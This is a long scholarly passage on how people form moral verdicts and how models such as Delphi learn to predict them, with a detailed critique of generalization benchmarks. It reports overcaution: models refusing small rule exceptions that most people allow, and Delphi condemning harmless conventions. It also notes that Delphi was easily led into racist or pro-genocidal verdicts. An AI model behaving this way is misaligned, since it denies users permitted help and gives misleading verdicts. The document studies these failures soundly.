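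People's verdicts also depend on what they have just read. The acceptance rates for Oscar's and Ned's acts differ by 16 percentage points, so if prior reading had no effect, at least 16% of people would accept Oscar's act and reject Ned's. When people judged both in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues presume that people answered alike because the stories were obviously similar. They later contacted people who had seen only one of the stories and had either accepted Oscar's act or rejected Ned's. After an average of 20 weeks, 33% of the 207 who replied gave the opposite verdict on the other story.

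A defender of moral grammar can say that the delayed answers show people's real competence, which a wish to look consistent had hidden. A critic can equally say that people who compare the two cases directly notice that they are alike and revise their first reaction. The data don't favour either reading. Either way, anyone who wants to predict a person's verdict has to know what else that person has just been asked.

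### How universal the verdicts are

Hauser and colleagues found that people judged Denise's case differently from Frank's in every group large enough to analyse, whatever their sex, age, education, religion or nationality. The sample covered 120 countries, but 2,218 of the 2,646 people were from the United States, only 24 were from India and 31 from Brazil, and everyone answered in English. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this bias. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* observes that most trolley research has used people from the West, on the implicit assumption that the results will generalize. But Feltz and May cite several studies that found the distinction between means and side effects in children and in non-Western populations, so the pattern probably isn't just an American one.

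Even if people everywhere gave the same trolley verdicts, that wouldn't show that the moral grammar is inborn, since people everywhere also learn that a dropped cup falls. Disagreement wouldn't refute the theory either, because universal grammar is supposed to allow for both English and Japanese, and a universal moral grammar might likewise let each child build a somewhat different moral code. Mikhail leaves open how much diversity there is. Until somebody specifies which moral codes the grammar rules out, surveys of trolley verdicts can give only weak support to the claim that it is innate. That claim depends mostly on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

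### What a child could learn from scoldings

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher, thinks that children learn more from their evidence than the argument allows. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose that a principle of statistical inference can explain how people come to draw subtle moral distinctions. Psychologists had already used the principle to explain how children learn words. This *size principle*, as stated in Peterson's *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), is that people generalizing from several examples should give more weight to hypotheses that pick out fewer objects.

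Suppose a small child is trying to work out a household rule about the rug. The rule might be narrow and forbid only dirtying the rug, or it might be wide and also forbid leaving dirt that someone else has put there. The narrow rule covers 10 kinds of act, such as walking on the rug in muddy boots, and the wide rule covers those 10 plus 10 kinds of neglect. The child sees *n* people scolded, all of whom had dirtied the rug.

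Both rules fit everything she has seen. But if all the kinds of violation that a rule covers are equally likely to turn up, then any particular one has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. For *n* independent violations the probabilities are (1/10)^*n* and (1/20)^*n*, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by

(1/10)^*n* ÷ (1/20)^*n* = 2^*n*.

After five scoldings, the evidence favors the narrow rule 32 to 1. A child who began by thinking the wide rule four times as likely as the narrow one should now think the narrow one eight times as likely. Without being told, she has inferred that leaving dirt alone is allowed, because nobody got into trouble for it.

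The narrow rule about the rug gains support because the wide rule made other scoldings likely, and they didn't happen. The pupil who was told to add 2 had no such evidence, because "add 2" and its strange rival both predict the first 500 numbers with certainty.

The 32 to 1 figure assumes that acts and neglect would be equally visible. Suppose instead that dirtying a rug is much easier to notice than leaving it dirty, so that even under the wide rule 90% of scoldings would be for dirtying it. Five such scoldings in a row would then have a probability of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, under the wide rule and 1 under the narrow rule, so the evidence would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.7 to 1. Real children's situation is probably somewhere in between. Peterson also considers the evidence for the size principle as a general law of human generalization far from conclusive.

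Sometimes people need even less evidence than the principle suggests. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an earlier finding that, after a single example of someone intentionally causing a forbidden outcome, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. In the rug example, one scolding gives odds of only 2 to 1, so these people must have already expected a rule of that kind. The expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people could also have learned it, because most of the rules they know are of that kind. Similarly, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each bag to be all one colour needs only one marble from the next bag to guess the colour of the rest.

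The same approach seems to work for some other biases. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir conclude from experiments and computational analyses that people can use ordinary statistical inference to learn rules that apply only to members of their own group, without needing any deep-rooted tribal bias.

Nativists can reasonably reply that the child with the rug already has the concepts of an agent, a cause and a violation, and somehow has just two rules to choose between, so Nichols's account assumes much of what needs explaining. Nativists have also mostly claimed that learning without innate moral knowledge is unlikely given what children actually see, not that it is impossible, so showing that it could happen doesn't answer them. The rules that ordinary adults seem to follow are also far more intricate than a rule about a rug, with exceptions for self-defence, duress and honest mistakes.

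Double effect is especially hard for the statistical account to explain, because children hardly ever see one person harm another to save several, whether as a means or as a side effect, and so have few examples to learn from. But the distinction has little effect on judgments when no physical contact is involved, and children often see people get into trouble for hitting and shoving. A learner who picked up a strong rule against rough handling, and a weaker sense that it is bad to use people, would give roughly the verdicts found in the trolley experiments. Nichols and his colleagues have shown that the fact that nobody taught children a rule is a poor reason to conclude that it is inborn, but they haven't yet shown how children learn the whole system.

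### Learning from text without a built-in grammar

Language models have changed this argument, though less than one might expect. Their developers didn't build in a grammar of English or a ban on battery, yet the models write grammatical sentences, including ones unlike any in their training text, and give sensible verdicts on many moral cases. This shows that a general-purpose learner can extract such knowledge from examples.

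But the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about the evidence a *child* gets. A child may hear about ten million words a year and would need a hundred thousand years to hear a trillion, while leading models train on trillions. The moral content also differs in kind, because the training text includes law reports, advice columns, and many philosophers' explanations of double effect using trolley cases. A model that judges Denise's act differently from Frank's may have read the answer and the reason for it, which most of Hauser's participants couldn't give.

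People also wrote the text that models learn from. If people do have an inborn moral grammar, their writing reflects it, and a model could pick up the pattern without having anything inborn. A model's success is therefore compatible both with the view that children are born with a moral grammar and with the view that they learn to make these judgments. Better evidence would come from a model that learned only from about as much speech as a child hears, with no philosophy, and then drew the same distinctions in new cases. Even that wouldn't prove that children learn in the same way, but it would remove the main reason for thinking that they can't.

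The origin of the human bias matters less to someone building a verdict predictor than whether the predictor has a similar one. A model could match the human bias closely on the kinds of case people write about and still differ on other kinds.

### A code that nobody wrote down

Moral grammar is hard to reconcile with McDowell's view that ethics can't be codified, because a finite grammar would be a codification even if the people who have it can't state it. Unlike a neural network's weights, Mikhail's rules are short enough to fit on a page, and an outsider could learn to apply them. If they gave the right verdict every time, McDowell could not dismiss them as mere machinery.

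He could reply, as he did about hidden mechanisms, that a grammar inferred only from people's verdicts does not help predict their next one. This objection is fair, but the theory partly answers it. Its distinction between means and side effects predicted that people would judge Ned's act more harshly than Oscar's, and Hauser and colleagues' participants did, though not by much.

McDowell's better reply is that Mikhail hasn't produced a complete code. Double effect requires that the good effects outweigh the bad and that the agent have no morally better alternative. Weighing five lives against one is easy. But if the choice were between five broken legs and one blinding, somebody would have to judge which was worse, and the grammar as stated doesn't supply the answer. "Privilege" leaves a similar gap. Hardly anyone would object if a man shoved a stranger out of the path of a train without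 his consent, but a list of every circumstance that excuses a shove might be very long. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke called their proposal a "fragment of moral grammar", and it covers the limits on how people may treat one another, which is where Wallace thought a code most plausible.

Even a complete grammar of this sort might not cover many kinds of new case. A grammar of English handles new sentences because they are new arrangements of familiar parts. The trolley cases are new in the same way. Our distant ancestors never saw a train, but they knew about grabbing, falling, being struck and dying, and a listener can build the act tree from those. The distinction between means and side effects may also apply beyond bodily harm. In one of Feltz and May's examples, spilled bleach is spreading towards five rare books. Many people think it is worse to use somebody's beloved book as a barrier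 than to divert the bleach so that it ruins one book as a side effect.

The difficulty begins when a case lacks these parts. If a company carelessly publishes the medical records of a million patients, it touches nobody and perhaps kills nobody, yet people readily call this wrong. Either the inborn rules are much more abstract than a ban on battery, or people are relying on something they learned. When Annie's robot messages her daughter based on Annie's own values, but Annie objects, it isn't clear whose act belongs at the root of the tree.

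If Greene is right that the alarm responds to typical violence, people may also react too weakly when a new technology lets someone use another person without touching him. Most people judge Ned's action permissible, but it isn't obvious that they are right.

A finite grammar could still return a verdict in all these cases. In *Rational rules*, Nichols argues that people learn a principle of liberty, which permits whatever the rules don't forbid. Under that principle, an act too strange to match any ban counts as permissible. An act that people had considered and found harmless would get the same verdict, so nobody could tell from the verdict alone whether people had considered the act.

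## Delphi: a model trained to predict everyday moral verdicts

Mikhail tried to write down the rules behind people's moral verdicts. Delphi, a neural network that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, instead learned to predict verdicts from 1.7 million examples. A visitor could type in a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and get back a verdict, such as "it's bad". General language models have since overtaken Delphi, but it is still the fullest attempt to learn moral verdicts directly from labelled cases.

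In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trace the idea behind Delphi to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would ask many people to judge many cases, look for patterns in their judgments, and extend those patterns to new cases. Rawls meant this mainly as a thought experiment and never carried it out.

### Where the examples came from

The developers assembled their collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from five existing datasets. Most of it comes from Social Chemistry, whose makers took 104,000 everyday situations from sources such as the Dear Abby advice column and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". They paid online workers to write rules of thumb about these situations, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The other four datasets supply very short stories, deliberately uncontroversial cases, offensive social media posts, and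 pairs of acts to compare.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, which the developers turned into roughly 1.45 million examples. The rule about the blender might appear as a statement, as a question, with its background story, and in a reversed form ("it's kind to run the blender at 5am") that Delphi had to reject. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that the people who supplied the labels were mainly educated, white Americans doing paid online tasks.

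Delphi's developers started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that some of them had already helped to train further on common-sense questions. This training helps because many moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen if the child did.

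When a user describes an act, Delphi labels it good, bad, or up to the individual, and adds a phrase such as "it's rude". If the user enters a claim instead, such as "women cannot be scientists", Delphi outputs agreement or disagreement.

### Phrases that reverse the verdict

Delphi's developers claimed it could handle new combinations of familiar features. In one of their examples, the verdict on "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". It becomes "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child, and "it's wrong" again if the purpose is to please a child.

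Adding up scores would be enough to produce those three verdicts, if saving a child scored highly and pleasing one didn't. Delphi's answers about ignoring a phone call are more impressive:

| Whose call you ignore | Outside working hours | During working hours |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's | "It's rude" | "It's okay" |
| Your boss's | "It's ok" | "It's wrong" |

Being at work counts in favour of ignoring a friend's call and against ignoring a boss's. As with Dancy's example of the drug that makes red things look blue, adding up fixed scores can't produce all four verdicts, so Delphi must have learned an interaction between the caller and the time of day. Evidently a model can learn from examples that the same fact counts for an act in one case and against it in another, at least when the subject is as familiar as office life.

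The developers chose these examples to show Delphi at its best, but they also tested it on a larger set of 259 cases, which they wrote by taking simple acts and adding or changing the context. Delphi's accuracy was 88.7%. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 75.4% with three sample cases in its prompt and, oddly, only 72.6% with thirty. Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points, which compares Delphi with the weaker GPT-3 result. This is decent evidence that Delphi could handle new combinations, though the additions mostly concern things people often write about, such as lawns, libraries and parties.

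Another experiment suggests that this ability came from training on more detailed situations. The developers trained one model only on simple situations such as "speaking", and another on a random 1% of the data, which included situations such as "speaking loudly in a library". Jiang and colleagues report that the second model was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), although it had about a seventh as many examples. Guarini's network likewise combined motives and consequences as the students did only after training on cases that had both.

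### What the 92.8% measures

The figure that Delphi's developers quote most often is that it gave the correct verdict on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank.

| Model | Sample cases in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | None, but trained on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2% |
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |

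Delphi's score is the average of two results from paid evaluators, who judged a sample of its written answers and found 91.2% of those about acts and 94.3% of those about claims plausible. People can find an answer plausible even if they would have given a different one. Delphi matched the original three-way label for an act 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always guessing the most common label. The top and bottom of GPT-3's range are not strictly comparable, because its 60.2% comes from matching labels rather than from evaluators' opinions.

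The test cases were also similar to the training cases. The developers trained Delphi on about 1.39 million examples and held back about 140,000 for the final test, on which it scored 93.0%. Both sets came from the same datasets and went through the same templates. If one version of the rule about the blender was in the training set and another was in the test set, the test case would have been new only in its wording. Either way, the score is evidence of how Delphi handles more cases of the sort that Reddit users and advice columnists discuss.

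A version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400, already scored 86.9%. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught it everyday morality. The base model had probably already learned a good deal of it from ordinary text, then learned from the labels how to express it in the form the test required. GPT-3 also did much better with thirty sample cases than with three. Some of what it learned from the samples must have been labelling habits, such as treating "eating apples" as up to the individual rather than as good.

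This affects the comparison with GPT-4, which had no samples to learn from, so its lower score is only weak evidence that it understood less about morality than Delphi did. GPT-4 is also now several generations old. Current general models can read a long account of a situation, ask about missing facts, explain a verdict and revise it when a user objects. Delphi gave one-line answers and could do none of this. Few developers would now train a separate model just to predict verdicts, and Delphi's mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. The objections to its method are still relevant, because people still test language models against the majority answers of paid crowds.

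### Greater goods and left hands

The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website could easily get it to produce racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and that a disclaimer appeared on the site within days. Delphi also classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as "okay", and gave a negative verdict only when the amount was $15 billion.

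Attractive wording could sway Delphi's verdict. Jiang and colleagues list "mass genocide for greater good" among the queries it got wrong, and say that the Norm Bank had too few cases in which people weigh costs against benefits. In the bear example, Delphi correctly let a good purpose excuse a killing. It had apparently learned that stating a good purpose makes an act more acceptable, but not how much such a purpose can excuse. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers on a milder case of the same problem, in which being in a hurry seemed to excuse running a red light.

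Delphi's accuracy on other cultures' customs was uneven. It labeled greeting people with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which the developers count as correct. But it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find this offensive.

The developers tested Delphi for prejudice using sentences that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they were about poor or homeless people. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have come from ambiguity, since the original wording can be a claim about the law or about what justice requires. A person might hesitate over that too, but probably no more for poor people than for other groups.

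Some inputs had no settled answer to check Delphi's verdict against. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called "becoming a robot" "bad" but "becoming a cyborg" "acceptable". Hardly anyone has had to judge either, but Delphi gave these verdicts in the same form as the one about the blender.

### Whose morality Delphi learned

If Delphi could judge new cases, it must have learned something more general than its examples. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to find out what that was by adapting questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They usually phrased each item in several ways because Delphi was sensitive to wording.

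Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal freedom than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with no statement that it is acceptable to harm someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi reflects the views of the young, liberal, well-educated Westerners who probably supplied most of the labels. This is plausible, but the evidence that these workers were liberal comes from general studies of people who do such tasks, not from records of the workers themselves.

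Delphi's general outlook did not always predict its verdicts on particular cases. It approved of diverting a runaway streetcar towards one man to save five, although it had rejected every item about harming some people to help others. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge, as well as the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas. Most people give the same verdicts in the streetcar and bridge cases, so Delphi predicted them well here. Fraser and colleagues suggest that it may have been reacting to the more violent word "push". The cases of Ned and Oscar, where nobody pushes anyone, would have been a better test of whether it distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect.

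Other answers were inconsistent. Delphi disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society, and also with the statement that such an action *may* be wrong, although one of the two must be true.

Delphi also judged harmless oddities more harshly than people do. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 descriptions of behaviour that breaks a convention, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these at about 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi classed 11 of them as wrong. Its developers deliberately included manners in the Norm Bank because some psychologists deny that there is a clear line between moral and conventional rules. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't justify these verdicts, because the people whose judgments Delphi should have predicted saw little or nothing wrong with the behaviour.

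### Averaging moral opinions

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no improvement in accuracy would make such a system safe. They start from a famous contest in which the average of people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check with a scale. They think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. In parts of Europe, most people may approve of discrimination against Roma, and a model that learned from their verdicts could reproduce the prejudice and present it as the correct answer.

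Delphi's developers say that it only describes what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that an output such as "it's wrong" prescribes how the user should act, whatever the developers intended. They add that people form and change their moral views through debate, and that users can't argue with a model or hold it responsible. The Norm Bank also mixes different kinds of advice. Delphi output "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are pregnant and for drinking it if you are Mormon, although the first is a matter of health and the second of religious law.

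They are right about the form of the output. Delphi's training could support "most of the American workers we paid would call this wrong", but not "It's wrong". This seems to be a fault in how Delphi reports its predictions, not in the idea of predicting verdicts, since a system could output the first statement or an estimate of how opinion divides. When Fraser and colleagues entered "aborting a baby", Delphi answered "it's acceptable", whereas the press had reported that an earlier version answered "it's murder". Neither answer shows that Americans are deeply divided. An estimate of the division would be less misleading, though, as Fraser and colleagues point out, knowing that 70% of people approve of an act doesn't settle what a machine should do.

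Jiang and colleagues (2025) reply that critics who stress moral disagreement overlook how much people agree on, citing evidence from comparative law, anthropology and psychology. They accept that Delphi is not fit to guide decisions. Their reply counts against the claim that a predictor has nothing to learn, but it doesn't answer the objection about the Roma, because a prejudice that everyone shared would be even easier to learn.

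### Adding explicit rules

The developers' better answer is that they never meant learned verdicts to be the whole of machine ethics. By 1971, Rawls himself had come to think that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", using general principles to correct common opinion and common opinion to correct the principles. In their 2025 paper, the developers propose a hybrid that does something like this.

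The hybrid rewords the description of an act and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and Delphi gives a verdict on each version and each part. A separate program infers what the act is likely to involve. Rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", then produce further verdicts. Many of these verdicts conflict, so a solver selects which to keep, and the majority verdict among those is the final answer.

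The solver looks for the selection with the highest total. It adds up the weights of the verdicts it keeps, plus one point for each conflicting pair of which it keeps at most one. Delphi's verdict on the whole description has a weight of 3, and each verdict from a part or a rule has a weight of 1. Suppose that Delphi classes the genocide as acceptable, and four verdicts from the parts and rules conflict with this:

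- Keeping all five gives 3 + 4 = 7, with no points for conflicts.
- Keeping only Delphi's verdict gives 3 for its weight and 4 for the conflicts, which is also 7.
- Keeping only the other four gives 4 for their weights and 4 for the conflicts, which is 8.

The solver therefore drops Delphi's verdict, and the hybrid's answer is that the genocide is wrong. With three opposing verdicts instead of four, all three selections would have tied at 6.

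The developers chose the weights that worked best on a set of trial cases, rather than taking them from Gert. So Gert's principles supply the considerations, and the developers' tuning decides how to combine them, a step for which Ross thought there was no principle. One advantage over Delphi alone is that a person can see which verdicts the solver dropped and change a rule that seems mistaken.

The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries that people had typed into the public website, and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The improvement is useful, but accuracy on the difficult queries meant agreement with the majority of five paid workers. Rawls wanted principles partly so that they could overrule a prejudice that most people share, and an answer that did so would have counted as a mistake on this test.

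## Rule-breaking and held-out dilemmas: how to test generalization to new cases

Delphi's score of 92.8% is poor evidence of how it handles *out-of-distribution* cases, meaning cases that the sources of its training examples would rarely or never have supplied. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) uses a looser definition, which counts a test as out-of-distribution if it shares no scenario with the training set. This seems too broad, because randomly splitting a set of distinct scenarios would satisfy it, even though we would expect the two parts to contain similar kinds of cases.

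### What can change between training and use

A predictor estimates a mapping from descriptions to verdicts. Since people disagree, we can treat this mapping as P(*y* | *x*), the share of people who would give verdict *y* to description *x*. The training distribution also determines P(*x*), how often each kind of description appears.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of cases, P(*x*), changes, but the probability of each verdict on a given case, P(*y* | *x*), doesn't. For example, a predictor trained on patients who refuse heart tablets might face Annie's case, which involves tuberculosis and a visiting granddaughter. People would have given the same verdict on her case before the training as they give now, but nobody had asked them. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 fails at this kind of shift, since the rule that gives 1002 is the same one that gives 4.

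In *concept shift*, people's verdict on the same description changes. If people got used to robots and stopped judging them more harshly than human carers for medicating patients by force, a predictor's answers would become outdated even on familiar cases. This would be a problem for users, but it wouldn't show that the predictor had generalized badly from its training verdicts.

There may also be no agreed mapping from cases to verdicts. If people split evenly on a case and stay split, a system should predict that split. But there may be no stable percentage to predict if their answers change with the wording of the question because their concept doesn't cover the case. This arguably happened with the concept of death when ventilators began to keep hearts beating in people whose brains had died.

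To test generalization under covariate shift, researchers need evidence that the predictor did not train on the case, as well as people's verdicts on it. To rule out concept shift, they also need to ask people again about some of the old cases, since different verdicts would mean that the mapping from cases to verdicts had changed. They need many people's verdicts on several wordings of the same case to find out whether people agree on a mapping at all.

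### Failing every new case and scoring 95%

Suppose a test for home-care robots has 1,000 cases, of which 980 resemble the training cases and 20 are of a new kind. A predictor gets 97% of the familiar cases right and all of the new ones wrong. Its overall accuracy is

(0.97 × 980 + 0 × 20) ÷ 1,000 = 950.6 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 95%.

If 2% of the cases in a test are new, a predictor that gets all of them wrong can still score 95% overall, the same as one that gets 95% of both new and familiar cases right. If the first predictor instead guessed at random between two verdicts on the new cases, its score would rise by only about one percentage point.

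The 95% is a fair estimate of how often the predictor will be right if new kinds of case make up 2% of what users ask about, but it is almost no evidence of whether the predictor can generalize. Reporting the new cases separately would expose the failure, but 20 cases are too few to measure success precisely. If a predictor got 18 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 68% to 99%. So testers need to collect unusual cases in much higher proportions than they normally occur. They also need separate scores for new wordings, new combinations and new kinds of case, because otherwise good results on the easiest sort of novelty can hide failures on the hardest.

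### Making sure that a case is new

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) wrote new test cases after the language models' training data ended, because the models might have trained on published ones. Each new case matched a published case. In one published case, for instance, a blind man brings his guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs, and in the new version a man with a disability brings a service dog.

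They also asked 115 people to judge either the old cases or the new ones. The models' judgments tracked people's on both, which counts against the models having simply memorized published results. People gave slightly less weight to the literal wording of the rules in the new cases than in the old ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Someone who reused the old human verdicts for the new cases might have counted the models' shift as an error. But swapping a guide dog for a service dog is at most a new wording, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a new kind of case.

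Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took other precautions. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and had a language model retell each one in neutral terms. Then they asked the model three times whether each story came from that forum, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never identified.

These precautions have a drawback, because the models judged the retellings while the human verdicts were about the original posts. If a retelling left out a remark that had annoyed the people who judged the original post, a model could judge the retelling well and still be scored as wrong.

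### How far people agree

The *human agreement ceiling* is the best score a predictor could reach when people disagree with one another. If 60% of people call an act wrong, a predictor that has to give one answer can match at most 60% of them.

Developers often score against the majority answer instead, which seems to raise the ceiling to 100%. But the majority of a small group may differ from the majority of the population. Suppose again that 60% of people would call an act wrong, and that the label is the majority answer of five people chosen at random. The probability that at least three of the five call it wrong is

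10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

So even a predictor that always gave the population's majority view would match only about 68% of the labels on cases like this. With 60 people per case, it would match about 93%. Five people labeled each difficult query for Delphi's hybrid version, so some of its apparent mistakes on the most divisive queries may have come from noise in the labels.

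Comparing percentages is usually more informative. Russo and colleagues asked a model about each dilemma as many times as they had human verdicts on it, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well where at least 90% of people agreed, but in the most divisive cases the gap for the GPT models was about 34 points. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time they were asked about a dilemma, usually "acceptable".

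A test against majority answers would have missed much of this. If people split 55 to 45, a model that always gives the majority verdict scores perfectly on such a test, even though its answers are 45 points away from the human split. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids this problem in a newer test of rule-breaking by comparing models with the share of 132 people who would break the rule in each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios involve four of Gert's rules, such as "Do your duty".

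### When people let someone jump the queue

Rules with exceptions are a good test of generalization, because a learner may know the rule but never have seen anything like the exception. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people about 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, and kept the answers of 301 participants.

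They found that the acceptability of skipping a queue was a matter of degree, and that no simple rule fitted people's judgments. One candidate rule was that you may go to the front unless you want the main thing the queue is for. This would explain why a customer who has dropped a spoon can ask for another without waiting, while one who wants a second soda has to wait. But the rule would also make a diabetic who urgently needs sugar wait in a deli queue, because the queue is for buying food. In one set of answers, 88% of people said it was fine for that customer not to wait.

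Awad and colleagues take the intermediate percentages as a first hint that people aren't using a simple rule. The hint is weak, because different people might be using different simple rules. If half of them never allowed queue-jumping and the other half allowed it only in emergencies, 50% would accept it in an emergency, even though everyone was following a simple rule.

Participants in the study also rated how the queue-jumper and the people waiting would fare, and how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. Ratings of what would happen if everyone did it had the strongest correlation with the verdicts. Whether participants gave the ratings before or after the verdicts made no detectable difference to the verdicts, which is some evidence against the possibility that they first decided an act was fine and then rated its effects favorably.

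The answer to "What if everyone in this situation did it?" depends on how "this situation" is described. The deli will be fine if everyone who urgently needs sugar skips the line, but the queue will collapse if everyone who claims to need something urgently does. The question covers endlessly many queues, which seems to support the view that ethics can be codified, but somebody still has to judge which description of the case is relevant. That is close to the ability McDowell thought no code could supply.

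### A rule made up for a summer camp

Earlier test sets for moral judgment mostly aimed at breadth. ETHICS, a collection of about 130,000 examples that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, also had a "hard" test set that left out examples existing models classified easily. This was a sensible guard against models that relied on giveaway words, but it didn't ensure that the remaining examples were unfamiliar.

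*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) instead examines only three rules in depth. Its test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short cases, 66 of them about queues, with verdicts from people in the United States.

In another 54, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage a neighbour's property. The stranger offers him between $100 and $1 million, or threatens to kill his son. Only 3% of people thought it was acceptable for Hank to break all the neighbour's windows for $100, while 87% thought it was acceptable to save his son by painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter.

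The last 28 cases are about a rule the researchers invented. A summer camp bans "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool to make a big splash. In some cases the ban is meant to keep water off the children's art, and in others to keep noise from distracting the children. When the ban was about noise, 70% of people let a girl jump in to escape a bee. When it was about the art, 32% allowed a jump by a very small child who never makes much noise but still makes a big splash.

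Because the reason for the ban varies, a learner can't succeed by giving every cannonball the same verdict. It has to work out whether a particular jump would defeat the rule's purpose and whether anything else matters more. But bees, noise and spoiled paintings are all familiar, so these cases are new combinations rather than new kinds of case.

Jin and colleagues scored models on whether they matched the majority verdict. The results below are F1 scores out of 100. A system that always gives the same answer generally scores lower on F1 than on accuracy.

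| System | All cases | Queues | Property | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always "not OK" | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi | 48.5 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 44.3 |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

Delphi's accuracy was 61.3%, barely above the 60.8% achieved by always answering "not OK". In nearly all of its mistakes, Delphi answered "not OK" to an exception that most people would allow.

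InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model of the time, did better when Jin and colleagues first had it answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose, but most of the improvement came from the queue cases. On the property cases it did no better than a system that forbids everything. On the invented rule, where it couldn't have picked up stock answers, it beat random guessing by less than six points. When the researchers asked it directly whether an act was consistent with a rule's purpose, it did about as well as chance. It also sometimes banned cannonballs when there was no art class to disturb.

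### Newer models and a bag of flour

These models are long obsolete, but a high score from a current model on the same 148 cases would be hard to interpret because the cases and their labels have been public since 2022.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared 303 people with later models on different cases. The models included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since overtaken. Each of the ten scenarios included a policy, and the researchers varied the size of the exception it would require. In one, a friend who is baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, but it costs $10.01. Among the participants, 92% would buy it. In another, 60% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 91% would refuse one 15 miles outside. The models refused most exceptions, often regardless of size.

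This resembles Delphi's rigidity, except that DiSorbo and colleagues asked the models to decide what to do, not to predict what people would do. A model that has learned to follow instructions closely might refuse to buy the flour even if it could predict that nearly everyone would. So the result is a good reason to worry about using such a model as a shopping assistant, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can predict human verdicts.

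To test generalization more directly, they then trained several copies of GPT-4o, each on 50 people's answers and explanations for a single scenario, and tested each copy on the other nine scenarios. Training reduced the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's from 42.6 percentage points to 23.6. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on 303 answers and explanations per scenario, the gap fell from 37.4 points to 15.8. The researchers checked whether the models had merely become more lenient overall and concluded that they hadn't.

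That is decent evidence of transfer, since a model trained on a scenario about flour had to decide cases about things like torn shirts and red lights. But every scenario has the same structure, with a policy, an exception and a yes-or-no decision. Fifty answers about one scenario also probably got the model to apply what it had already learned about when people bend rules, rather than teaching it much about human values.

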